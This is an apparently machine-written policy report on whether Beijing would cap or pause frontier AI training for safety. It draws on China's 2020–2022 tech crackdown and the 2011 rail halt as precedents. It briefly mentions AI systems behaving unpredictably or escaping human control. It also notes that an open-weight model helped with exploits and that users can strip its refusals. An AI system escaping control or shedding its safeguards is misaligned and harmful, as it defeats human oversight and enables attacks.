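# Would China's leadership restrain frontier AI development for safety reasons?

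## What restraint would mean and who in China could order it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models. The Chinese companies operate under a one-party state that polices what their products tell the public, invests public money in the companies, and counts on AI for economic growth and for its position relative to the United States. The Chinese Communist Party has halted or reshaped whole industries at short notice. It slowed the high-speed railways in 2011, and in 2021 it all but abolished a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. Its leaders also say that AI must stay under human control, but it is much less clear whether they would restrain Chinese frontier developers in the same way for safety reasons.

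The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI came out in favour of some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article. Much of the American reluctance rests on the belief that China is close behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

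### Five levels of restraint

Restraint means a state decision that makes AI development or release slower, narrower or less capable than developers would choose. Such decisions cut to very different depths:

1. Limits on what a service may say. Example: a chatbot has to deflect questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings.
2. Permission before public release. Example: a company must register its chatbot with a regulator, after a security assessment, before the public can use it.
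3. Limits on publishing or exporting weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Example: a developer needs a licence before it posts a model for download abroad.
4. Removal of dangerous capabilities. Example: a developer must make its model unable to help design a pathogen.
5. A cap or pause on training. Example: the state forbids any training run above a set amount of computing.

There is plenty of evidence about speech limits and release permission. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, developers filed 238 generative AI services in 2024 with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, up from 64 in 2023. The evidence about open weights is indirect. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that Beijing could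 certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Because it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the leading Chinese models of 2026, he infers that officials did not regard any of these releases as an unacceptable risk.

Indirect evidence suggests that dangerous capabilities are only lightly restricted. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, though less often than other Chinese models. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working software exploits. GLM-5.2 is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it, so users who host it themselves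 can remove the refusals Z.ai trained in. A serious rule on dangerous capabilities would therefore have to require developers to remove the capabilities themselves from the weights.

Nobody has documented a Chinese order that capped or paused frontier training for safety reasons. The report's question depends on this level of restraint because the other four leave the growth of capabilities largely alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same distinction about American policy: a rule that makes laboratories hold back finished models for testing delays public access, while a limit on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, slows development itself. A developer that may not release a model can still run it in-house and use it to build the next one, so requiring permission before release may come too late to keep people able to direct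 or stop an AI system.

A cap must also be low enough to constrain Chinese developers. Training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its more speculative estimates for two other 2025 models are 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10²⁶ for the American Grok 4. By these estimates, a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would have ruled out Grok 4 but neither Chinese model, so if Beijing had announced one that year, it would have been very weak evidence of restraint.

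### Three motives that can produce the same order

If Beijing barred Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, from publishing its next set of weights, outsiders could not tell why from the order alone. Officials might fear that someone would use the model to attack Chinese power stations, or that it would act in ways nobody could correct. They might fear for Party rule, because dissidents could run the model beyond the censors' reach. Or they might think the model too valuable to give away to Americans.

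Protecting Party rule is the motive with the longest record. A Carnegie Endowment study of how China makes AI rules (2023) found that information control was a central goal of the country's first three major measures, which covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Webster doubts that this motive would lead to a clampdown on model weights. Getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks, some political discipline is built into the models' weights, and the best models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would prompt a clampdown, though they had not by August 2026.

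Officials' treatment of DeepSeek's investors and staff reflects the motive to protect AI as a strategic asset. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that authorities in Zhejiang province screen investors before they meet the company's leadership and have told headhunters not to approach its staff, and that some employees have handed over their passports. Officials have expressed fear of accidents mostly in speeches. Xi Jinping, for example, closed his address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 by calling for better measures against loss of control.

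The motive behind an order limits how far it is likely to reach. Officials who worry about political speech can stop once chatbots give the approved answers. Those who want to keep a valuable asset in China can stop once the weights stay there, and they have every reason to want more training. Of the three motives, only the fear of accidents or loss of control leads naturally to a cap on training. But the motives can overlap. An AI system that no one can stop would threaten the Party along with everybody else, and Webster relays Matt Sheehan's observation that "control" in Xi's phrase refers to more than the risk of an AI system going rogue. Leaders who saw loss of control as a threat to their own rule would have a much stronger reason to act than leaders who saw only a technical hazard.

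### Who could give the order

In China the Party stands above the government. Its Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of leaders under general secretary Xi Jinping, makes the most important decisions. Party commissions turn those decisions into policy and press the ministries to carry it out. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission does this for the internet. Xi set it up as a "leading group" in 2014 and raised it to a commission in 2018. According to the Asia Society, he reportedly put his close aide Cai Qi in charge of it in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, is the commission's general office, which makes it a Party body as well as a state one.

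Sheehan, who has mapped the rest of the system for American negotiators in Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*|

, matches each ministry to a subject. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, coordinates AI policy across the government. Judging by their remits, the bodies below the Standing Committee could reach for these restraints:

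| Body | What it handles | Restraint within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, data, filing of public AI services | Speech limits, release permission |
| NDRC | Economic planning, coordination of AI policy | Slower approval of data centres and investment |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Technology export licences | Limits on exporting weights |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses of AI, technical standards | Standards that models must meet |
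| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research and its long-term effects | Conditions on state-backed research |
| Ministry of State Security | Counter-espionage, state secrets | Secrecy rules for staff and models |

No ministry would ordinarily be responsible for capping AI training. The NDRC could restrict the supply of data centres, but an open order to stop would almost certainly have to come from the Standing Committee or a Party commission. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

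The ministries' relative influence changes with the leadership's priorities. Singer and Sheehan describe the science ministry leading after the 2017 national AI plan, the CAC dominating from 2020, and the NDRC gaining influence after the economy weakened and ChatGPT exposed China's lag in AI. Officials infer such shifts from the order in which agencies sign a regulation. The NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

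Local governments have a different stake, as investors and customers. Between 2013 and 2018 the state created an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year, many of them in inland areas that private investors avoided, and Beijing later directed these funds towards AI. Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. A long halt would hurt provinces with targets like that.

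China has no independent regulator with its own legal mandate that could force a halt the leadership did not want. The CAC answers to a Party commission, ministers owe their posts to the Party, and the courts work under Party leadership. Beijing has also put off a comprehensive AI law, so no statute fixes the level of danger at which training must stop. Firms do try to influence the rules, though. Baidu quietly lobbied for softer generative AI rules in 2023, and the final text adopted many of the changes that Chinese experts had proposed. Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue in a study, summarised in Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, that companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help to shape the safeguards. But a firm that fails to persuade has no court or neutral agency to turn to, so an order to stop could take effect very quickly.

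### "Development and security"

Chinese officials rarely say they must choose between growth and control. Webster traces their standard formula to Xi's 2014 declaration that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition ..." The 2023 generative AI rules commit the state to equal emphasis on both. Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai also covered both. The first of his four views on AI favoured openness and innovation, and the second called for risk awareness, security and controllability. Webster disagrees with commentators who quoted only the line about open source and concluded that Xi backed open weights without reservation. Webster thinks the government knows the two aims can conflict, insists on having both, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

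The formula can justify almost any decision. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled an analysis of the softened 2023 rules with a phrase common in Party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." By that reasoning, a pause in training would itself be a security risk. An official who wanted a pause could cite the other half of Xi's sentence.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety", as in workplace safety, and "security", as in the Ministry of State Security. English speakers usually use "AI safety" for accidents and loss of control, and "security" for attacks and threats to the state. When the Party's Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting in July 2024, called for a system of AI *anquan* supervision, the word alone did not make clear which it meant. Singer and Sheehan report that before late 2022 "AI safety" in China largely meant content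 control, and that senior academics close to the government have since begun to speak of catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. A Chinese document that promises AI safety is therefore weak evidence of concern about frontier AI unless it names the danger.

### The companies and their distance from the frontier

China's industry ministry counted more than 6,600 AI companies in December 2026 and valued the core industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), according to the Bulgarian daily 24 часа's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. Only a few matter for a cap on frontier training. Three are technology giants: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, which owns TikTok and has a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users; and Tencent, which runs WeChat. The others are start-ups. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge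 fund High-Flyer. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, after a year in which its revenue was only $105 million. Moonshot was also preparing to list there, according to NDTV, which cited a Bloomberg report.

Most of these companies give their best models away, and they are poor by American standards. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the policy institute GovAI, notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. American export controls keep advanced chips scarce.

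Most estimates put Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI found that since 2023 every model at the frontier of its capabilities index had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had followed seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14. Those data end in December 2025. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves, accounting for their difficulty, and defines the lag as the age of the American model with the same estimated ability, which for V4 Pro was GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag had appeared to be about two months. CAISI later matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

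Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, was the strongest challenge to these figures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model significantly below the latest frontier systems in cyber tasks.

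Some of the disagreement comes from whether the gap is measured in test scores or in months. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". A small difference in scores can coexist with a lag of many months, because older tests no longer separate strong models well. In CAISI's results, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions. On PortBench, an unpublished software test that developers could not train on, they scored 44 and 78.

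By late 2026 the gap seemed more likely to widen than to close. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap might reach nine months, as Washington closed loopholes in the rental of chips and American laboratories made their models harder to copy. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best public American model then scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. That estimate relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which starts from an American advantage of roughly 16 to one in computing power. It is much less certain than the measured lag.

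Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak, and that economic growth also favours tighter control. If they are right, leaders who believe the gap is 3 per cent are more likely to impose limits than leaders who believe it is nine months. But since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, high confidence has favoured tighter control while a weak economy has favoured looser control, and Singer and Sheehan do not predict which will have more influence.

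### What to ask of each past halt

Past interventions are the best available guide to how the leadership would treat frontier AI, provided that one asks the same things of each:

- What triggered it: a fatal accident, a political challenge, a move by a foreign government?
- Who decided, the top leadership or a ministry acting within its remit?
- Which motive best explains the order, given what officials did as well as what they said?
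- What actually stopped? New projects may halt while existing ones carry on.
- What did it cost, and did the cost fall on private investors, on local governments or on growth as a whole?
- How long did it last?
- What ended it? A halt that officials lifted once inspectors had finished their work is different evidence from one that they abandoned when the economy slowed.

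## The 2020–2022 crackdown on platform companies

Between November 2020 and July 2022, Chinese officials stopped what would have been the world's biggest share offering, fined two companies a total of more than 26 billion yuan, closed most of the country's private tutoring centres and limited children's online gaming to three hours a week. Most of the targets ran platforms, meaning apps or websites that connect users with sellers, drivers or entertainment. The crackdown is the best recent evidence of how fast the leadership can act against private technology companies. Because officials eased off in 2022, it is also evidence of how much economic damage they will tolerate.

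### Ant and Alibaba

Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay and offers loans to its users. It planned to raise $35 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. In late October Jack Ma, who co-founded both companies, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. On 2 November the central bank and the regulators of banking and insurance, securities, and foreign exchange summoned him and two Ant executives, according to Pandaily's *Shanghai and Hong Kong Halt Ant Group's IPO* (2020). Fortune (2020) reported that Ant would have to accept the same limits on capital and borrowing as a bank.

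The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the day after the summons. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites one article of the national rules on share offerings and one of the exchange's own rules, but its main ground is the summons. Regulators had called in Ant's leaders and were changing the rules for financial technology, so Ant might no longer qualify to list. The exchange did not accuse Ant of breaking any law. Ant kept its business but suspended the Hong Kong half of the $35 billion offering, and on 5 November it agreed with its underwriters to refund the Shanghai investors. In the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021), officials called this the issuer's own decision, which the exchange "respects and supports".

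Alibaba's punishment took longer because the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) had to build a case under the Anti-Monopoly Law. Its officials raided the company on 24 December 2020 and fined it on 10 April 2021 for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. The law allows a fine of 1 to 10 per cent of annual sales, and SAMR chose 4 per cent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, or 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). Alibaba accepted the penalty the same day, according to TechNode's *China regulator fines Alibaba $2.8 billion for antitrust violations* (2021), and its executives said that neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would materially affect the e-commerce business. SAMR also sent Alibaba a letter of "administrative guidance" that, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, went well beyond the conduct it had investigated. Alibaba had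 to file compliance reports for three years.

### Didi

Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York at the end of June 2021, although regulators had reportedly warned it against doing so, according to DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022). On 2 July the CAC opened a review under the Cybersecurity Review Measures, and early in the investigation it ordered app stores to remove 25 of Didi's apps, according to Compliance Week. Didi could not add new users for about a year, and in May 2022 it gave notice that it would leave the New York exchange. The CAC did not announce the legal finding that justified these restrictions until 21 July 2022, about a year after imposing them. It fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), which RTHK (2022) put at more than 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue, and fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan each.

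*Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case* (Webster, 2022) translates the CAC's explanation of the fine. The CAC listed 16 violations and counted 64.7 billion pieces of personal information that Didi had handled illegally, including 107 million facial-recognition records. It relied on three laws. Two of them, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, took effect in September and November 2021, after the review had begun. The CAC justified applying them by saying that Didi's violations dated from 2015 and had continued under each new law. It also accused Didi of activities that seriously affected national security. Citing national security, it refused to publish the details. China Media Project pointed out that nobody had explained what these activities were.

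### Tutoring and gaming

On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021). Local governments had to stop approving new companies that taught school subjects to children in compulsory education, roughly ages six to 15, and re-register existing ones as non-profits. Tutoring companies could no longer raise money on the stock market, take foreign investment, or teach those subjects at weekends and in school holidays. An opinion is a policy instruction, and lawyers at Akin Gump noted in *New Mainland China Official Government Opinion on the Off-Campus Tutoring Education Sector* that this one set no enforcement measures or timings of its own. It still applied from the day of release. Companies had until the end of 2021 to become non-profits, and in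 December the education ministry announced that the authorities had already shut 84 per cent of tutoring institutions.

Overseas-listed tutoring companies lost $77 billion in market value within a week, according to the Lokmat Times. New Oriental, the largest of them, laid off 60,000 people in 2021. Its founder said that revenue fell by 80 per cent and that severance, broken leases and refunds cost nearly 20 billion yuan, Bloomberg's *China’s Top Education Firm Cut 60,000 Jobs After Tutoring Curbs* and Caixin's *China’s Biggest Private Tutor Laid Off 60,000 Staff in 2021* (2022) reported. A former education official had estimated that the whole industry employed about 10 million people.

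*The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the ban's effect from everything else that happened in 2021 by comparing cities with many school-age children, where tutoring had been a bigger business, with cities that had fewer. Job postings by tutoring companies fell by 89 per cent within four months, and the number of companies leaving the industry tripled. Arts and sports teaching, which officials had encouraged, also shrank, partly because the same entrepreneurs often owned both kinds of business. The paper roughly estimates that the ban eliminated more than three million job openings in four months and reduced value-added tax revenue by at least 11 billion yuan over 18 months.

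The gaming rules were milder. On 30 August 2021 the National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses books and games, issued a notice that limited minors to playing online from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. It took effect two days later. Xiao (2021) calculated in *People's Republic of China Legal Update* that this cut the legal maximum from 13.5 hours in an ordinary week to three. The direct cost was small, because players under 16 accounted for 2.6 per cent of what Tencent, the largest games company, earned from games in China.

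The regulator did more damage by freezing new game licences for about nine months, until April 2022. Some 14,000 gaming-related firms closed between July and December 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *China gaming crackdown*, and Tencent waited 18 months for its next major licence. Sales in the Chinese market fell by 10.3 per cent in 2022, to 265.9 billion yuan. Dou (2023), in *China's Gaming Sales Revenue Drops for First Time in Nearly a Decade*, attributes the fall partly to fewer launches and tighter restrictions. Companies kept making games and expanded abroad. Tencent's studio TiMi opened another office, in Singapore, and Chinese companies' overseas revenue rose by 6 per cent in the first half of 2022 (Euronews, 2022). A similar freeze on new AI models could push developers to do more of their business abroad.

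### How campaign-style enforcement works

In a campaign, the leadership names a problem, several agencies act on it together, and most companies change their practices before anyone has proved a case against them. In ordinary enforcement, one agency investigates one company under the law that agency enforces.

China had had an anti-monopoly law for more than a decade but rarely used it. According to *Weekly Review 2021/18* (2021) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the government began to act after the Party leadership announced a campaign against monopolies at a meeting in December 2020. SAMR raided Alibaba the same month, issued guidance for technology companies in February and imposed the fine in April. Two days after the fine, financial regulators summoned Ant again and made it loosen the links between Alipay and its loan products. The next day, SAMR, the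 CAC and the tax administration called in 34 platform companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. Caixin's *Beijing to Big Tech* (2021) reports that the companies had one month to inspect themselves and fix any violations, after which the agencies would punish offenders severely. SAMR soon published 12 of their pledges to obey the law.

Making an example of one company saves the state a great deal of work. In KrASIA's *After fining Alibaba, China turns scrutiny to 33 more big tech companies*, Shanghai lawyer Huang Kai said that abuse of dominance is very hard to prove, because an agency must define the market, identify the abuse and show the harm. Once regulators had done this for Alibaba, the other 33 companies could look at the result and decide that resistance was pointless. In 2022 the CAC openly stated this purpose, promising to "let each case be a warning".

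Local officials had their own reason to enforce the tutoring rules, because the Party made progress on them part of how it evaluated education in each county. An official who protected tutoring companies would have had to explain a poor result. In gaming, the warning came in early August 2021, when state media attacked the industry, at one point as "spiritual opium", and share prices plunged, as Fortune (2021) reported. Tencent tightened its own limits on minors that month, but the regulator imposed stricter ones.

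The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *Agility Over Stability* (2022) that such campaigns tend to arrive suddenly because power is concentrated in a few top leaders, who are chronically short of information about what companies are doing. Regulators leave an industry alone while the leaders favour it, and the public has to complain loudly to be heard. When the leaders change their minds, agencies and companies all move at once. Zhang told the HKU Bulletin (2022) that China went from a lax approach to an aggressive one "in a few short months". Dangers in frontier AI are hard to see, and few members of the public could complain about them, so if Zhang is right, the leadership would probably notice them late and then overcorrect.

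### Which motives resemble AI safety

In *The Great Rectification*, Creemers finds six goals behind the campaign: managing macroeconomic risk, controlling content, answering social concerns, correcting market imbalances, limiting foreign risks and supporting technological development. Officials gave a different reason for each action, some more convincing than others.

Financial risk explains a good part of the Ant case. Ant was lending without the capital that a bank must hold, and regulators who wanted to change this had good reason to act before investors bought shares priced on the old rules. But the halt came less than two weeks after Ma's speech, and Anne Stevenson-Yang of J Capital Research told Fortune (2020) that regulators were "telling Jack Ma what his place is". Concern about financial risk and a wish to discipline Ma probably both played a part, and the evidence does not show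 which mattered more.

Data security only partly explains the crackdown on Didi. By the CAC's own account, the company had been breaking the rules for seven years. The change in the summer of 2021 was its New York listing, reportedly made against advice. The CAC also complained that Didi had refused to carry out regulators' clear requirements and had been "feigning compliance", which suggests that disobedience mattered as much as the data. Social concerns look like a more genuine motive for the rules on tutoring and gaming. Tutoring companies had not defied anyone, and the Party's text on tutoring dwells on parents' anxiety and expenses. The gaming regulator said that many parents had found the 2019 limits too lenient.

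Financial regulation is the closest parallel to AI safety. Regulators wanted Ant to hold a buffer against a failure that had not happened, much as a safety regulator might want a developer to show that it can control a model before it trains a larger one. Concerns about data security would more likely lead officials to keep a model in China, and social policy to limit what chatbots do to children. Protecting party authority is not a safety motive, but it could strengthen one, since a developer that ignored an order to halt a dangerous training run would be in Didi's position. The state was not reacting to an accident in any of these cases, unlike in 2011, when it halted railway and nuclear projects for that reason.

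### The retreat from 2022

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy into four eras, each with its own mix of economic strength and technological confidence.

| Era | Conditions | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5 per cent; China sees itself as catching up | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021; Chinese firms lead in facial recognition | Action against platforms, first rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
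| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022; ChatGPT and American chip controls | Looser rules, support for developers |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | DeepSeek's success; a weak economy | Rapid adoption of AI, closer supervision of leading firms |

On this account, the leadership went after platforms when it believed the economy and the technology sector were strong enough to withstand it. The economy was rebounding from the first pandemic lockdowns, technology companies had high valuations, and many in the Party thought China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. By the end of 2022, growth had collapsed, property developers were failing and people were protesting against lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. The NDRC began pressing for checks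 on how proposed regulations would affect business confidence. Regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI in 2023, and Xi met leading entrepreneurs in February 2025.

Beijing began to retreat from its campaign against platform companies months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By January 2022, Vice Premier Hu Chunhua was calling for stronger efforts to keep employment stable, and regulators resumed issuing game licences in April. China Policy's *Didi fined C¥8 bn for data security breaches*, written that July, reports that many experts took the fine as a sign that the data crackdown was about to end, and that the economic slowdown was pushing Beijing towards more predictable regulation. Economic weakness therefore seems to have been enough to ease the pressure on platforms, though ChatGPT may have mattered more for the AI rules that followed.

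Officials restarted game licensing and closed the Didi investigation, but they kept the ban on for-profit tutoring and the limits on children's gaming. *China gaming firms toe the line* (Ye, 2022) cites industry sources and analysts who said the licence freeze ended because companies had made major changes to their business and because the freeze was hurting the economy. If the first reason is right, officials ended the campaign because it had changed companies in the way they wanted.

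### Proof of capacity, or a lesson in cost

Some of the evidence suggests that Beijing can stop any industry it chooses. It halted Ant's listing in a day and shut most tutoring institutions in five months, and no company won a lawsuit against the state. A cap on AI training would require the same power to make companies obey orders.

The tutoring ban also shows the limits of that ability. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed households and compared places with stricter and looser enforcement. It found that the policy raised both enrolment in private tutoring and family spending on it. Officials had closed the companies, but parents still wanted their children to pass exams, and tutoring continued in forms that were harder to police. Minors could get round the gaming limits by borrowing or buying an adult's account. In both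 cases the state was much more effective against registered companies with shareholders than against the activity itself.

The opposite view is that the leadership learned never to repeat such a crackdown. The lifting of the licence freeze, Hu's worries about jobs and the NDRC's new influence all support this view. Yet the state itself lost little money. The tutoring ban reduced value-added tax revenue by an estimated 11 billion yuan or more over 18 months, less than SAMR collected from Alibaba in one fine. Investors, many of them foreign, lost far more. Workers also suffered heavily, which seems to have worried officials most. But the lockdowns and the property market were larger causes of the 2022 slump, so leaders need not have blamed the crackdown for it.

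Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes a new campaign against platforms, this time over ruinous competition, with a "negative list" of 49 prohibited practices that officials first tried out in the hotel and restaurant trades. The campaign is narrower than the one in 2021, and its stated purpose is to help the economy. This probably means that leaders still use their power to stop companies, but when growth is weak they target it more carefully and try to avoid mass lay-offs.

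### What differs in frontier AI

A halt to frontier AI development would be easier because it would involve fewer companies. SAMR brought 34 platforms into line with one meeting, and China has fewer than ten developers that matter at the frontier. These developers also employ few people. A pause in training at DeepSeek or Moonshot would put far fewer than 60,000 people out of work, so it would largely avoid the job losses that did most to soften the earlier campaign.

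It would be much harder to tell whether AI developers had obeyed an order to halt training. Tutoring centres have customers and premises, and games need a licence before they can earn money, whereas a training run happens in a data centre, serves no customers and may never lead to a public product. Chinese officials can see more than outsiders because they can inspect facilities, and state entities took board seats at some technology companies during the crackdown. But the CAC accused Didi of feigning compliance even though Didi ran a public service with tens of billions of records to examine. A developer could hide a training run more easily, for example by splitting it between sites or describing it as commercial work. Foreign governments would find it harder still to confirm a halt, which matters if Beijing would agree to one only in exchange for an American halt.

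The greatest difference from frontier AI is strategic value. In 2021 the leadership could treat tutoring and games as dispensable, or even as a drain on talent that China needed elsewhere. Supporting technological development was one of the six goals Creemers identifies, and Singer and Sheehan write that many in the Party expected strict regulation to steer innovation towards more valuable uses. AI was among the industries that stood to gain from the crackdown. A cap on frontier training would take money and talent away from the technology the leadership was trying to promote, a sacrifice that none of the actions of 2020 to 2022 required.

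## The rail and nuclear halts of 2011

High-speed rail and nuclear power, unlike tutoring and online games, had strategic value. Tu (2011) pointed out in *A Warning for China's Nuclear Sector* that senior leaders backed both for economic growth, that China had acquired both technologies by trading access to its market for foreign know-how, and that both carried risks too large to ignore. The State Council stopped approving new nuclear projects in March 2011 and new railway projects that August, each time after an accident. These halts are the closest precedents for slowing a prestige technology on safety grounds.

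### The collision at Wenzhou

Railways can detect trains by running a weak current through the rails of each section of line. A train's wheels short the circuit, and the control centre's display shows the section as occupied. On the evening of 23 July 2011, during a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute, a fuse blew in a signal assembly near the city of Wenzhou in Zhejiang province. The signal should have turned red when it failed, but it showed green, and the failure apparently also stopped the section from detecting trains. A technician noticed three other faulty signals but missed this one.

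Railway Gazette describes what happened next, drawing on the official report. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, told the driver of train D3115 to proceed with caution and stay below 20 km/h if he met red lights. The defective signalling stopped D3115 in the faulty section, where it did not appear on the control centre's display. The driver could not reach the dispatcher by radio. The dispatcher saw an empty line and let the next train, D301, proceed. After more than seven minutes, D3115 began to move, entered a working section and reappeared on the display. The dispatchers tried to warn D301's driver, but the trains collided less than a minute later.

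Four carriages fell more than 20 metres from a viaduct. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172, according to Han (2012), although other counts of the injured exceed 190. Train D301 was travelling at 99 km/h, a moderate speed for a passenger train, so high speed was not the cause.

The public was as angry about the aftermath as about the crash. Workers dug a pit beneath the viaduct and pushed the front of a train and other wreckage into it. An unnamed railway employee told 郑州晚报 (2011), Zhengzhou's evening newspaper, that the site was too cramped for heavy rescue equipment, and that crews had also buried wreckage after a 2008 accident, once investigators had collected evidence. Critics replied that officials should have preserved the scene as far as possible. They also accused officials of clearing the track while people might still be alive, and of reopening the line within the 72 hours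 when rescuers have the best chance of finding survivors. Rescuers had found a two-year-old girl alive 21 hours after the crash.

Millions of internet users accused the government of mishandling the disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to slow its high-speed trains*. Propaganda officials reportedly told newspapers not to investigate the crash or link it to the growth of high-speed rail, but many journalists ignored them. *工程传播视野中的重大工程事故及其应急管理* (张, 2019), a Chinese study of how information spread after the crash, found that fragmentary news led to rumours and damaged the government's credibility. After talks with families and a legal review, officials raised compensation for each death from a provisional 500,000 yuan to 915,000.

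### What the government ordered

On 27 July Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a State Council meeting about the crash. The council's work safety commission, 国务院安委会 (2011), then sent the first orders, on safety in general, to every province and to the central state-owned companies, citing a run of serious accidents that month. Three senior officials of the Shanghai Railway Bureau had already lost their jobs.

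On 10 August, 18 days after the crash, the State Council suspended approval of newly proposed railway lines and ordered a new safety assessment of approved projects that builders had not yet started (Wang, 2011, *Bullet trains told to reduce speed*). It also sent inspectors to lines in operation and under construction, and put the State Administration of Work Safety in charge of them instead of the Ministry of Railways. Work on existing projects could legally continue, although some headlines described the suspension as a halt to all new construction.

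Trains designed for 350 km/h slowed to 300, those designed for 250 to 200, and trains on upgraded older lines from 200 to 160. The Los Angeles Times called it the first general cut in speeds since China began expanding its railways in 1997. A few days later the manufacturer China CNR recalled 54 trains from the new Beijing–Shanghai line after repeated stoppages there, according to Progressive Railroading.

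The speed cuts did not fix the fault that caused the collision. The railway minister, Sheng Guangzu, said that his staff had dealt with that separately by checking every stretch of line with the same signalling system and taking remedial measures. Slower trains did reassure frightened passengers and leave more room for error across the network. International Business Times' *China freezes new railway projects after high-speed train crash* linked the suspension to "growing public concern", and RNZ's *China halts all new rail projects* (2011) relayed the BBC's view that the episode was a huge embarrassment for a government that had treated the network as a matter of national prestige. Safety and the Party's standing were both reasons for these measures, so it is hard to separate their influence.

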